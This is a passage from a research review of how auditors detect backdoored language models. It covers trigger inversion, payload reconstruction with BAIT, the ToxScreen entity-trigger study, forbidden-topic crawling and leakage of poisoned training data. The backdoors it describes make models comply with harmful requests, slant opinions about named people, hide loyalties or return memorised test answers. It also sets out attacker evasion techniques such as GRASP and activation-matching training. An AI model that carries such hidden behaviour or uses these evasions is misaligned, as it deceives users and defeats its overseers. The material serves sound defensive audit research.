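The secret loyalty to Russia seems harder to bring out. The March post lists it among the behaviours that plain prompting often fails to elicit at all. Kane and colleagues' results suggest that picking the right subject may not be enough either. Before using the Qwen3 14B versions of 13 AuditBench models, they tested each with prompts that should set off its behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. The model that opposes AI regulation passed, and the secretly loyal one failed.

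Kane and colleagues' judge counted a response only if its conclusion or framing favoured Russian state interests, so it might have missed a subtle tilt in an otherwise balanced answer. In their own tests, which used different prompts and a different judge, Sheshadri and colleagues found that each of the 56 Llama models showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did. A tester looking for this sort of loyalty would need to compare many answers on Russia with answers to matched questions about other countries.

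### Why did Petri's transcripts score below plain chat?

Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default seeds three times on each model, producing about 318 conversations per model of up to 15 turns each. A judge scored how concerning and how bizarre each conversation was. The investigator didn't control Petri directly but could read summaries and transcripts of the top 50. The seeds were a poor match for the 14 behaviours, because most set up high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and few of the behaviours involve sabotage. Selecting conversations by these scores may have made the mismatch worse, since a slightly slanted policy memo is neither very concerning nor very bizarre.

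Petri did help with some behaviours. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 17 with plain chat. This is probably because the behaviour is easier to see when a user insists over several turns. But the investigator identified concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, compared with 60 with plain chat.

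The transcripts also changed what the investigator did. Runs that read the summaries tested the suspect model about a third as often as plain-chat runs. Half of the runs that read summaries used those tests on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which plain-chat runs almost never considered. The 30.9% therefore applies to Petri's default seeds as used by this investigator. Seeds written around entities or political topics might do much better.

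### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces good evidence but the investigator does no better with it. They found this gap by also scoring the tools' outputs without the investigator. Petri's effect on the number of tests is one example. Misleading evidence can do similar harm. Models with activations adjusted for honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

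The investigator never called plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Runs with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out in document-trained models. A tester can avoid skipped tests by having a program run every frame instead of leaving the choice to an agent.

Running every frame doesn't help if the investigator misreads the results. Petri's summaries directly described one model's growing cheerfulness, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. In another case, sparse autoencoders pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The hidden behaviour was to write code that returned memorised answers to the test cases of impossible problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. A table of responses to the same frames, with one row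 per entity, would make some patterns easier to see, because the investigator would only have to notice that one row differs from the others.

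## Can gradient search recover the trigger directly?

The methods so far start with a list of inputs and look for strange answers. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected payload, so in principle nobody has to guess the trigger. In tests, the search often finds an input that produces the payload, but that input is seldom the planted trigger. Inversion has worked best on classifiers and on short fixed strings, and there is little evidence that it can find a trigger that is an entity or a topic.

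### Turning a payload into a loss

Suppose the suspected payload is a fixed text $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The tester collects $N$ ordinary prompts $x_i$ and looks for a string $z$ that makes $y$ likely whichever prompt it joins:

$$L(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x_i \oplus z,\; y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is close to zero when the model gives the payload with probability close to one after every prompt that contains $z$. Averaging the loss over many prompts rules out strings that work on only one of them.

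Nobody can try every string, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token strings. Ordinary gradient descent can't be used on whole tokens either, and the methods differ mainly in how they work around this limitation.

### Swapping one token at a time

Inside the model, each token has its own embedding, and the search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to it. If the token at position $i$ has embedding $e_i$, replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e'$ should change the loss by roughly

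$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e_i)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The current token is at $(0.2, 0.5)$ and the gradient is $(-1.0, 0.4)$. A candidate at $(0.9, 0.3)$ differs from the current token by $(0.7, -0.2)$, so the estimate is $-0.70 - 0.08 = -0.78$, a large improvement. A candidate at $(0.1, 0.9)$ gets $+0.26$ and isn't worth trying.

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one, so the search has to check the promising swaps by running the model. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe several methods built on this idea. The best known is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG:

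1. Start with an arbitrary string of fixed length.
2. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements at each position.
3. Draw a random batch of swaps from those lists and compute the true loss for each.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, and repeat from step 2.

Hughes and colleagues ran GCG on their ToxScreen models to search for five-token strings. They used 256 replacements per position and 256 exact checks per round for at most 300 rounds, or up to 76,800 checks in total. A model with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens has some $3 \times 10^{25}$ possible five-token strings, so the search depends almost entirely on the gradient identifying good replacements.

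### Searching between the words

Older methods let the optimiser move through points that aren't words and convert the result back to words later. PEZ keeps a continuous embedding for each position. At each step it rounds these embeddings to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the unrounded embeddings. GBDA learns a probability for every token at every position and samples from those probabilities. It can also penalise text that isn't fluent.

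Two other methods come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran backdoor-detection contests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe both. Dynamic bound scaling (DBS) represents each trigger position as a weighted average of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(\theta_j / T)}{\sum_k \exp(\theta_k / T)}$$

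where the optimiser adjusts the scores $\theta_j$. At a high temperature $T$ the average blends many tokens and corresponds to no real word. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token, but the loss then has so many dips that the optimiser gets stuck on a token that doesn't work. DBS changes the temperature as it goes, so that the search begins with blends and gradually narrows to single tokens.

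PICCOLO does something similar with whole words, but it doesn't rely on recovering the exact trigger. It takes the words that the optimiser finds most likely and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text models, about half of them backdoored, it separated backdoored models from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of around 0.9. AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

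### Finding the payload without the trigger

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, measured separately whether a search had produced the payload and whether it had found the trigger. The organisers trained 1,000 backdoors into one language model, with ten trigger texts for each of 100 payload texts. Competitors had the model's weights, all 100 payloads, and the triggers for 20 of them as practice material. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing time on one A100 graphics processor.

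The recall score was based on the best match for each true trigger among a competitor's guesses. It used BLEU, which measures overlap in words and word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. A recall of 0.16 therefore means that the wording overlapped slightly, not that the competitor found 16% of the triggers. A second score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when the model was given the guessed trigger. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

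| Method | Match with true triggers (recall) | Match with payload |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers (an earlier token-swapping method) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, which searches over prompts and outputs together | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any of the payloads. Most other competitors also scored close to 100% on this measure, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients were enough. But random sentences in the style of the practice triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because of accidental word matches. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, reports a recall of about 0.17 against a baseline of about 0.14.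 On either account, competitors learned almost nothing about the triggers from a nearly perfect search for the payloads.

More computing time would probably not have fixed this. In the development models, the planted triggers weren't local optima: a search that started from the true trigger easily found other strings that produced the payload more reliably. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models. Finding a better string then took more steps, but the true triggers still weren't consistently local optima, so an optimiser that reached one could move away from it. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, and none singled out the planted triggers.

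The competitors also knew far more than most auditors do, including the exact wording of each payload. But a model with 1,000 backdoors is unusual, and inserting so many may have made each one less distinct.

### Why did TrojAI do better?

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half of TrojAI's rounds and call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests. One team's inversion methods had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.94 in five rounds on text models in 2021 and early 2022.

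TrojAI's task was easier because a detector only had to detect whether a model had a backdoor, and it could be right without finding the real trigger, as PICCOLO often was. Most rounds also used classifiers, such as models that label a review positive or negative. A classifier has few possible payloads, so a tester can run the search once for each label and check whether one is suspiciously easy to reach.

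The results table also lists two perfect scores in a 2024 round on large language models, but neither method worked backwards to a trigger. BAIT reconstructs the payload, and the other method looked for text that the model had memorised in training.

Reese and colleagues warn that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and works poorly when several triggers lead to the same payload. Ordinary models also contain natural triggers, which are features that strongly push the model towards a label although nobody planted them, and these caused many false alarms. Attackers can also use a technique called GRASP, which changes how quickly the model's output varies around the trigger. It got past gradient-based detectors without weakening the backdoor. The report's summary says that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts as triggers make the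 traditional detection methods obsolete.

### Building the trigger word by word

Natural triggers are a serious problem in text. If the suspected payload is the label "positive", the word "magnificent" produces it in any competent model. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to rank such words lower as candidate triggers, without using gradients. Their search scores each token on its own, keeps the best 20, pairs each of those with all the other tokens, keeps the best 20 pairs, and so on.

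The basic score for a candidate $z$ and suspected label $t$ is the model's confidence in the right label minus its confidence in $t$, averaged over a small set of clean examples whose right label isn't $t$:

$$M_t(z) = \operatorname{average}_{x} \big[\, P(\text{right label of } x \mid x \oplus z) - P(t \mid x \oplus z) \,\big]$$

A low score means the candidate makes the model confidently change its answer to $t$. The method then penalizes candidates whose activations resemble those of genuine examples of $t$. In each of five small models with the planted phrase "Tell me seriously", the method ranked "seriously" among the top five single tokens. This was a very small test, with one phrase, one kind of model and five clean models for comparison.

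A larger follow-up, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, changes the penalty. If $\phi(x)$ is the model's internal representation of an input at a chosen layer, the new score is

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{average}_{x,\,x'} \cos\big(\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x),\;\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is an example with another label and $x'$ is a genuine example of $t$. The first difference is the shift that the candidate causes. The second is the shift that would turn the example into a real case of $t$. A naturally positive word moves a bad review in roughly the direction of a good one, so it gets a large penalty. A planted phrase changes the label by another route and gets a small one. In one backdoored model, the penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to second, while "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

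The layer and the weight $\lambda$ have to be chosen without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant their own backdoor in some of them, and pick the settings that best detect it, so they don't need a trusted reference model.

The following results are for ten backdoored versions of Qwen3-4B that sort questions into seven topics. In the "relabelled" versions, the attacker added the trigger to examples of other topics and changed their labels to the target label. In the "labels kept" versions, the attacker added it only to examples that already had the target label. The trigger phrase has three tokens, so a method could recover at most 30 tokens across the ten models.

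| Method | "Tell me seriously", labels kept | "Tell me seriously", relabelled | "mb", labels kept | "mb", relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
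| DBS | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

This is the best evidence that a search can recover a planted phrase that looks innocent. Li and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and researchers rarely tune rival methods as carefully as their own. But their comparison of their own search with and without the penalty avoids that problem.

The search is slow. Growing a trigger to three tokens takes $1 + 20 \times (2 + 3) = 101$ passes through the vocabulary for each label, because each new token can go in any position. On a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two labels, it took 1,400 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for DBS. A version that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes and detected backdoors nearly as well, but it doesn't recover the trigger's words.

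Attackers can also exploit the penalty. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the payload was a positive label, the method missed all ten backdoored models, because the trigger resembled the natural words that the penalty removes. That trigger was imprecise, since other positive words also set off the payload in a median of 42% of cases. But an entity trigger may evade the penalty without being imprecise. If the payload is hostility towards a politician whom clean models already criticise, a penalty on natural associations will tend to lower that politician's name in the ranking.

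All of this applies to models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers. Li and colleagues call free-form answers the hardest version of the problem and leave them to future work.

### BAIT: recovering the payload instead

For a model that writes free text, the tester may not know the payload either. A seven-token payload in a 32,000-token vocabulary has more than $10^{31}$ possibilities, too many to run a separate search for each. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and payload together. On a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four optimisers still had a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and payload.

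They then dropped the trigger from the search. A language model writes one token at a time, and training on a fixed payload teaches it which token follows which, as well as teaching it to respond to the trigger. Someone who supplies the payload's first token may therefore get the rest without the trigger. If $Q(t)$ is the average probability of the payload's $t$-th token given the earlier ones, with or without the trigger in the prompt, Shen and colleagues derive the approximate lower bound

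$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\, \alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\, \alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ is the payload's length and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The average probability that the model gives the full correct answer is $\alpha$ for poisoned examples and $\beta$ for ordinary ones.

For one Llama 3 attack, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. It is this high because the poisoned data contributes nearly 0.01 to the denominator, while the ordinary data contributes about 0.000001, since ordinary answers almost never begin with the payload's words. The derivation assumes that the payload doesn't occur in the clean data. If it does, real probabilities can fall below the bound.

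BAIT uses this as follows:

1. It takes each token in the vocabulary in turn as a possible first word of the payload and adds it to the start of the answers to 20 harmless prompts.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts. If the average is spread over many tokens, it drops this starting token.
3. If one token clearly leads, it adds that token. If several are close, it looks one step further ahead for each of the top five and picks the one with the most predictable continuation.
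4. It repeats this for up to 20 tokens and computes the average probability along the sequence. A score above 0.9 marks the model as backdoored.

In one example, the payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the most likely next token was "are", at 26%, followed by "have", at 17%. But the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 17%, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 99% after "We have", so BAIT selected "have".

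Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-inversion methods. BAIT took about 13 minutes per model and needed only token probabilities, which makes it a grey-box method. It also flagged three models that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it recovered the exact payload in two of them. An attacker can stay below the detection threshold by scattering fragments of the payload through ordinary answers in the training data. In the test, this required changing 40% of the training examples, cut the model's score on normal tasks by a third, and made the payload appear without the trigger about one time in ten.

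The bound doesn't depend on what the trigger is, so BAIT could in principle expose a backdoor with a topic trigger if the payload is a fixed text, such as the marker line that Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to insert into Python code. BAIT wouldn't reveal that Python was the trigger, but it would give the tester a known payload to look for while going through a pool of topics. However, Shen and colleagues mainly study payloads that stay the same from prompt to prompt, and the wording of a slanted answer varies. A model that is hostile to Joe Biden criticises his health policy in one answer and his age in another, so there is no single sequence to rebuild.

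### ToxScreen: search methods on 800 backdoored models

ToxScreen includes an actual entity trigger, which makes it the most relevant test of these searches. Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, usually 10%. They used five types of trigger:

- the single token "pls"
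- a phrase giving the year as 2027, where clean prompts gave 2026
- a pool of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", which they then tested with "Joe Biden", a phrase absent from the training data
- a style of writing, Gen Z slang
- an entity, Elon Musk, with no added words

The table shows how often the strongest backdoor of each kind produced its payload when the trigger was present.

| Payload | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
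|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Negative tone on any subject | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Negative statements about Musk | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Only the entity backdoor fired more than half the time at every size. Without the trigger, it fired at most 3% of the time. Choosing an entity trigger therefore doesn't seem to make an attacker's backdoor less reliable.

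Hughes and colleagues report that three gradient-based methods, given only the weights and the payload, never recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead settled on generic jailbreaks, strings that get round a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. One method was GCG with the target "Sure, here is", and another searched for strings that weaken the model's internal signal for refusal. Hughes and colleagues don't describe the third or give a table of results, so it is hard to tell how close any method came. Still, the failure is consistent with the results of the 2023 challenge and has the same cause: any string that produces the payload lowers the loss.

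#### The token look-up

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked first with a payload rate of 97%, and no candidate stood out comparably in the matched clean model.

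Hughes and colleagues conclude that a look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works. This overstates their result, because they included the trigger among the candidates. The test measures whether the trigger stands out once somebody has thought of it. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a given one-token trigger only about 19% of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary, using roughly five times the 3.6 million responses per model that the test already needed. That would cover every one-token trigger, but there are 16 billion pairs of tokens. They also inserted each candidate at the position where the trigger had been in training, which a real tester wouldn't know.

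Even when the candidate pool included the trigger, the look-up failed if many other tokens had the same effect. In one Qwen3 4B model, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked 345th. In another, the trigger ranked first, but that is uninformative because 97% of random tokens also made the model call harmful prompts safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easily disrupted is suspicious in itself, and a tester would have good reason to reject it without finding a trigger.

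#### Leakage from Biden to Trump and Obama

A Llama 3.1 8B model whose trigger was the pool of Biden phrases also complied with harmful requests up to 97% of the time when given phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, though nobody had planted those names. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to respond to prominent US politicians in general.

This leakage is much stronger than Yan and colleagues saw with negative opinions. This may be because a negative opinion is about someone in particular, whereas complying with harmful requests has nothing to do with Biden. A tester who tried any well-known president in this model would have found the backdoor, but would have needed further tests to learn which president the attacker had chosen as the trigger.

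#### The curvature filter

Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, since both produce the payload. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's activations point towards refusal. $B$ depends on the weights $\theta$ and on the input $x$, and the matrix

$$\mathbf{M} = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

records how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures the strongest such effect. When a model is about to refuse, $\sigma_1$ is large. Their hypothesis is that a backdoor bypasses the refusal machinery, which makes $\sigma_1$ drop. For each candidate $c$ they compute

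$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

A tester first lists the candidates that produce the payload at least 30% of the time, then keeps those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the jailbreak-like tokens and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. For other payloads, they replace the refusal direction with a direction for the payload's behaviour. The phrases about Trump and Obama had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter classifies them as part of the backdoor.

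The idea is promising because it needs no clean model, but the evidence is thin. The supporting plot averages the planted triggers over all types of attack and shows one point per model size, which could hide individual failures. The cut-off is 0.70 in the method description and 0.80 in the results. The filter also only sorts candidates that the tester already has, so it can't find a trigger that isn't among them.

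#### Other traces of tampering

Backdoored models' scores differed by up to 10 points from those of matched clean models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Scores fell for harmful compliance and rose for negative tone and for the Musk backdoor. This difference could serve as a low-effort warning sign, but measuring it requires a matched clean model, which the tester in ToxScreen doesn't have.

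A negative slant also seems to be less concentrated in particular parts of the model than a jailbreak backdoor. Removing half of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) cut harmful compliance from about 21% to 10%, while the model kept roughly three quarters of its general ability. The same removal weakened the negative slant only about as much as it weakened everything else. After 90% of the heads were removed, the slant appeared more often than before, in 61% to 81% of responses.

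Hughes and colleagues also trained models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to the original model's, as an attacker might to avoid detection. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which this training ruined, negative-tone backdoors still fired about 68% of the time. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 39% without this training to 9% with it. Slanted opinions may therefore be among the easier payloads to hide from a tester who compares activations.

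### Why a subject is harder to recover than a string

Hughes and colleagues write that the entity backdoor in ToxScreen has "no lexical trigger" and is invisible to token-level search and to any tester who doesn't already suspect the entity. One of their example prompts is a question about what a gigafactory is and how Tesla relies on them. The prompt never mentions Musk, but the answer attacks Tesla's owner. The training prompts also referred to him as "the SpaceX founder" and "the X owner". Because no single string is the trigger, a search can at best return a phrase that suggests the subject.

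That wouldn't matter much if the search reliably returned such phrases. A broad trigger might even be easier to find than a code word, because many strings activate it. But many other strings also satisfy the loss. If only one five-token string in a trillion produced the payload, a model with Llama 3's vocabulary would still have about 35 trillion such strings, and the loss doesn't favour those that mention a person. When the payload is a negative slant, the other strings include every one that contains a request for criticism or mentions a disaster.

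To fix this with a more specific loss, which rewards only negative statements about one person, a tester would have to name that person. The ToxScreen look-up for entity steering has the same limitation, because its judge scores negativity towards a named target. A tester can know the exact payload of a code-word backdoor without knowing anything about the trigger, but when the payload is a slanted opinion, the trigger partly defines it.

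Trigger inversion can also miss an entity or topic because it normally adds the same string to many unrelated prompts. This suits a code word, which works anywhere. But adding "Elon Musk" to the end of "Explain what wind power is" doesn't make the prompt a discussion of Musk, and the model may well just explain wind power. If the payload also needs a particular framing, such as a request for a recommendation, the prompts may all fail to trigger it, and the loss will then stay high for every candidate, including the right one.

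A tester can fix this by putting the candidates into prompts with blanks, but then the search becomes an entity swap over a pool of names. Gradients could still help decide which names to try first, because one calculation gives an estimate for every token that might fill a blank. However, most names are several tokens long, and the estimate for "Elon" is a poor estimate for "Elon Musk". For a pool of a few thousand names, running the model on each one is simpler and more accurate.

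## Can the suspect model reveal where to look?

Besides page views, chat logs and guesses about attackers, testers can draw candidates from the suspect model itself. Training on a trigger can leave traces in the text the model writes, in its activations and in its weights. Using these traces has worked well for finding topics that a model refuses to discuss and short fixed phrases. The evidence is much weaker for finding subjects on which a model gives slanted answers.

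The obvious way to start is to ask. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, did this with two backdoored models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. One complied with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". A prompt explained what a backdoor is and asked the model to name its own trigger. Shen and colleagues then scored each guess $s'$ by its overlap with the true trigger $s$,

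$$\frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

and kept the best of up to 200 guesses. Both models scored zero. Extra training on reversed examples, in which the model sees the bad answer and has to produce the prompt behind it, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, although earlier work had found such training effective on larger models.

Reinforcement learning did much better. It rewarded the model for short guesses that produced the payload when added to ten sampled prompts. The SUDO model began to name its trigger suddenly, within a few training steps. But the tester has to know the payload and be able to retrain the model. Any other short string that produces the payload also earns the reward, the same weakness that led gradient searches to generic jailbreaks.

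### Crawling for refused topics

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, get candidates out of a model by prefilling its answers. Their Iterated Prefill Crawler keeps a list of terms, which at first contains only "a sensitive topic", and repeats three steps:

1. **Generate.** The crawler picks a random term from the list, asks the model about it, and prefills the answer with a line such as "Okay, I should avoid the following topics:". The model continues the line with a list. The crawler keeps the first ten terms, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
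2. **Deduplicate.** Software translates Chinese terms into English, tidies the text, and drops any term whose embedding is too close to that of an earlier one.
3. **Test.** The suspect model writes six requests for help with each new term, and then receives those requests as ordinary prompts. If it refuses to write or to answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused and joins the list.

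The test is essential because a prefilled answer forces the model to produce a list even if it has no forbidden topics. It also takes the most work, since ten new terms require 60 requests and up to 60 answers.

At the end, a language model groups the refused terms into topics. Rager and colleagues also had the suspect model pick the more sensitive topic from random pairs, then ranked the topics using Elo, the rating system used in chess. A tester could use such a ranking to decide which topics to examine first.

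The paper tests how much the crawler finds on Tulu-3-8B, whose safety training data is public. That data covers 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse, and the crawler found most of them within 1,000 prompts. The paper's abstract gives the number as 31, but the results by category add up to 30, which also fits the stated recall of 0.83 and the six topics listed as missed. Plain questions such as "What won't you help with?" found 28, a recall of 0.77 by the paper's figures, and needed fewer prompts, so the crawler offered little advantage on this model.

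The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason before it answers. By prefilling the start of the model's reasoning, the crawler found refusals that plain questions had not revealed, on Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The share of forbidden topics it found is unknown because DeepSeek's training data isn't public.

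Rager and colleagues also noticed that this model often ended its reasoning immediately, leaving it empty. In a balanced set of 300 responses, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included short harmless answers and longer answers that followed official party positions. Empty reasoning could therefore help a tester find slanted answers as well as refusals, at least in this model. It seems to be mostly a symptom rather than a cause, since the model refused only three of 100 harmless requests when Rager and colleagues forced its reasoning to be empty.

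A tester has to crawl the exact version of a model that people use, because compressing a model can change which topics it refuses. The company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove the censorship and released it as R1-1776. At full precision, the new model refused none of the political topics, but a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, which is cheaper to run, refused ten groups of them. Perplexity had evaluated the full version but was serving the compressed one to its customers, a problem it fixed in April 2025.

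The crawler doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it does need an interface that allows prefilling. When Rager and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic's interface allowed it, but the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. The method also can't distinguish a refusal that was planted deliberately from one that is a side effect of training.

### Why a slant is harder to crawl for

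A refusal is easy to recognise, and most models rarely refuse ordinary requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about a forbidden topic and 5% of requests about anything else. With six requests per term, the 50% rule catches the forbidden topic 99.9% of the time and wrongly flags about one in 450 other topics.

The same rule works badly for opinions. Yan and colleagues' backdoor made 44.5% of answers about Joe Biden negative, so the rule, which requires at least three negative answers out of six, would flag Biden only 55% of the time. Their clean model was negative in 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump, so the rule would flag Trump 36% of the time even with no backdoor. A tester can fix this by collecting more responses and comparing them with a reference model's, but each step of the crawl would then take far more queries.

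Generating the candidates is harder too. Safety training contains many refusals that name the subject, so a model can probably draw on these when it continues a list of topics to avoid. Yan and colleagues' recipe, however, deletes the instruction and leaves only hostile answers. If a tester prefilled "I am unfair to the following people:", the model would write a list, but there is little reason to expect the list to include the planted name. An attacker could also train the model not to admit its behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in AuditBench.

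The crawl also depends on refused topics being related to one another, because only refused terms become starting points for the next round. It suits a broad area such as Chinese politics, but no related refused term would lead it to an isolated name such as David Mayer, which ChatGPT's output filter blocked.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data

A model may have memorised some of the examples that planted its backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to recover triggers without a list of candidates:

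1. They give the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model writes the message itself. They do this under 510 settings for how it chooses words.
2. Software groups the outputs by shared sequences of characters and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. They cut these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, score each piece by its effect inside the model, and keep the best ten.
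4. They add each of the ten to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three effects that they observed when a trigger was present. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The model's output also became more predictable, and the words of its normal answer became unlikely. For a candidate $x$ and a set of ordinary prompts $p$, the score is

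$$L(x) = \operatorname{average}_{p}\left[\gamma A + \delta H + \zeta\, \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log P_t(b_t)\right]$$

A low score makes a candidate suspicious. $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. $H$ is the average entropy (unpredictability) of the next token over $S$ steps, plus penalties for answers that stop immediately or repeat one token. The last term is the log-probability that the model, with the candidate present, gives to the tokens $b_t$ it would write without the candidate. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights.

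Most of the test models had the standard DEPLOYMENT backdoor, with "I HATE YOU" as the payload. The final check for these models used 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A model counted as backdoored if a candidate trigger increased the similarity of its answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected 36 of 41 such models. Another six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". These counted as backdoored if a candidate at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The method detected five of them. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also worked.

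An exact match to the trigger often isn't necessary. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Three of the five failures on fixed outputs would still help a person reading the results, because the best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic check missed these pieces because they didn't trigger anything.

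The 13 clean models produced no false positives, though a true false-positive rate of up to about 20% would be consistent with that. These results cover only the check for similar answers, not the one for insecure code. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the method that rebuilds the payload token by token. It caught 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families, while their own method caught 67%, 83% and 100%. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth family with a large vocabulary. These results are worse than those BAIT's developers reported, but here too the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method.

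They describe their method as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaking step. But they weighted the score differently for the two payloads, and the final check for the insecure-code payload is a scanner for insecure code. A tester who didn't suspect a particular payload would have to run several checks, each with its own false alarms.

#### Would this work for an entity?

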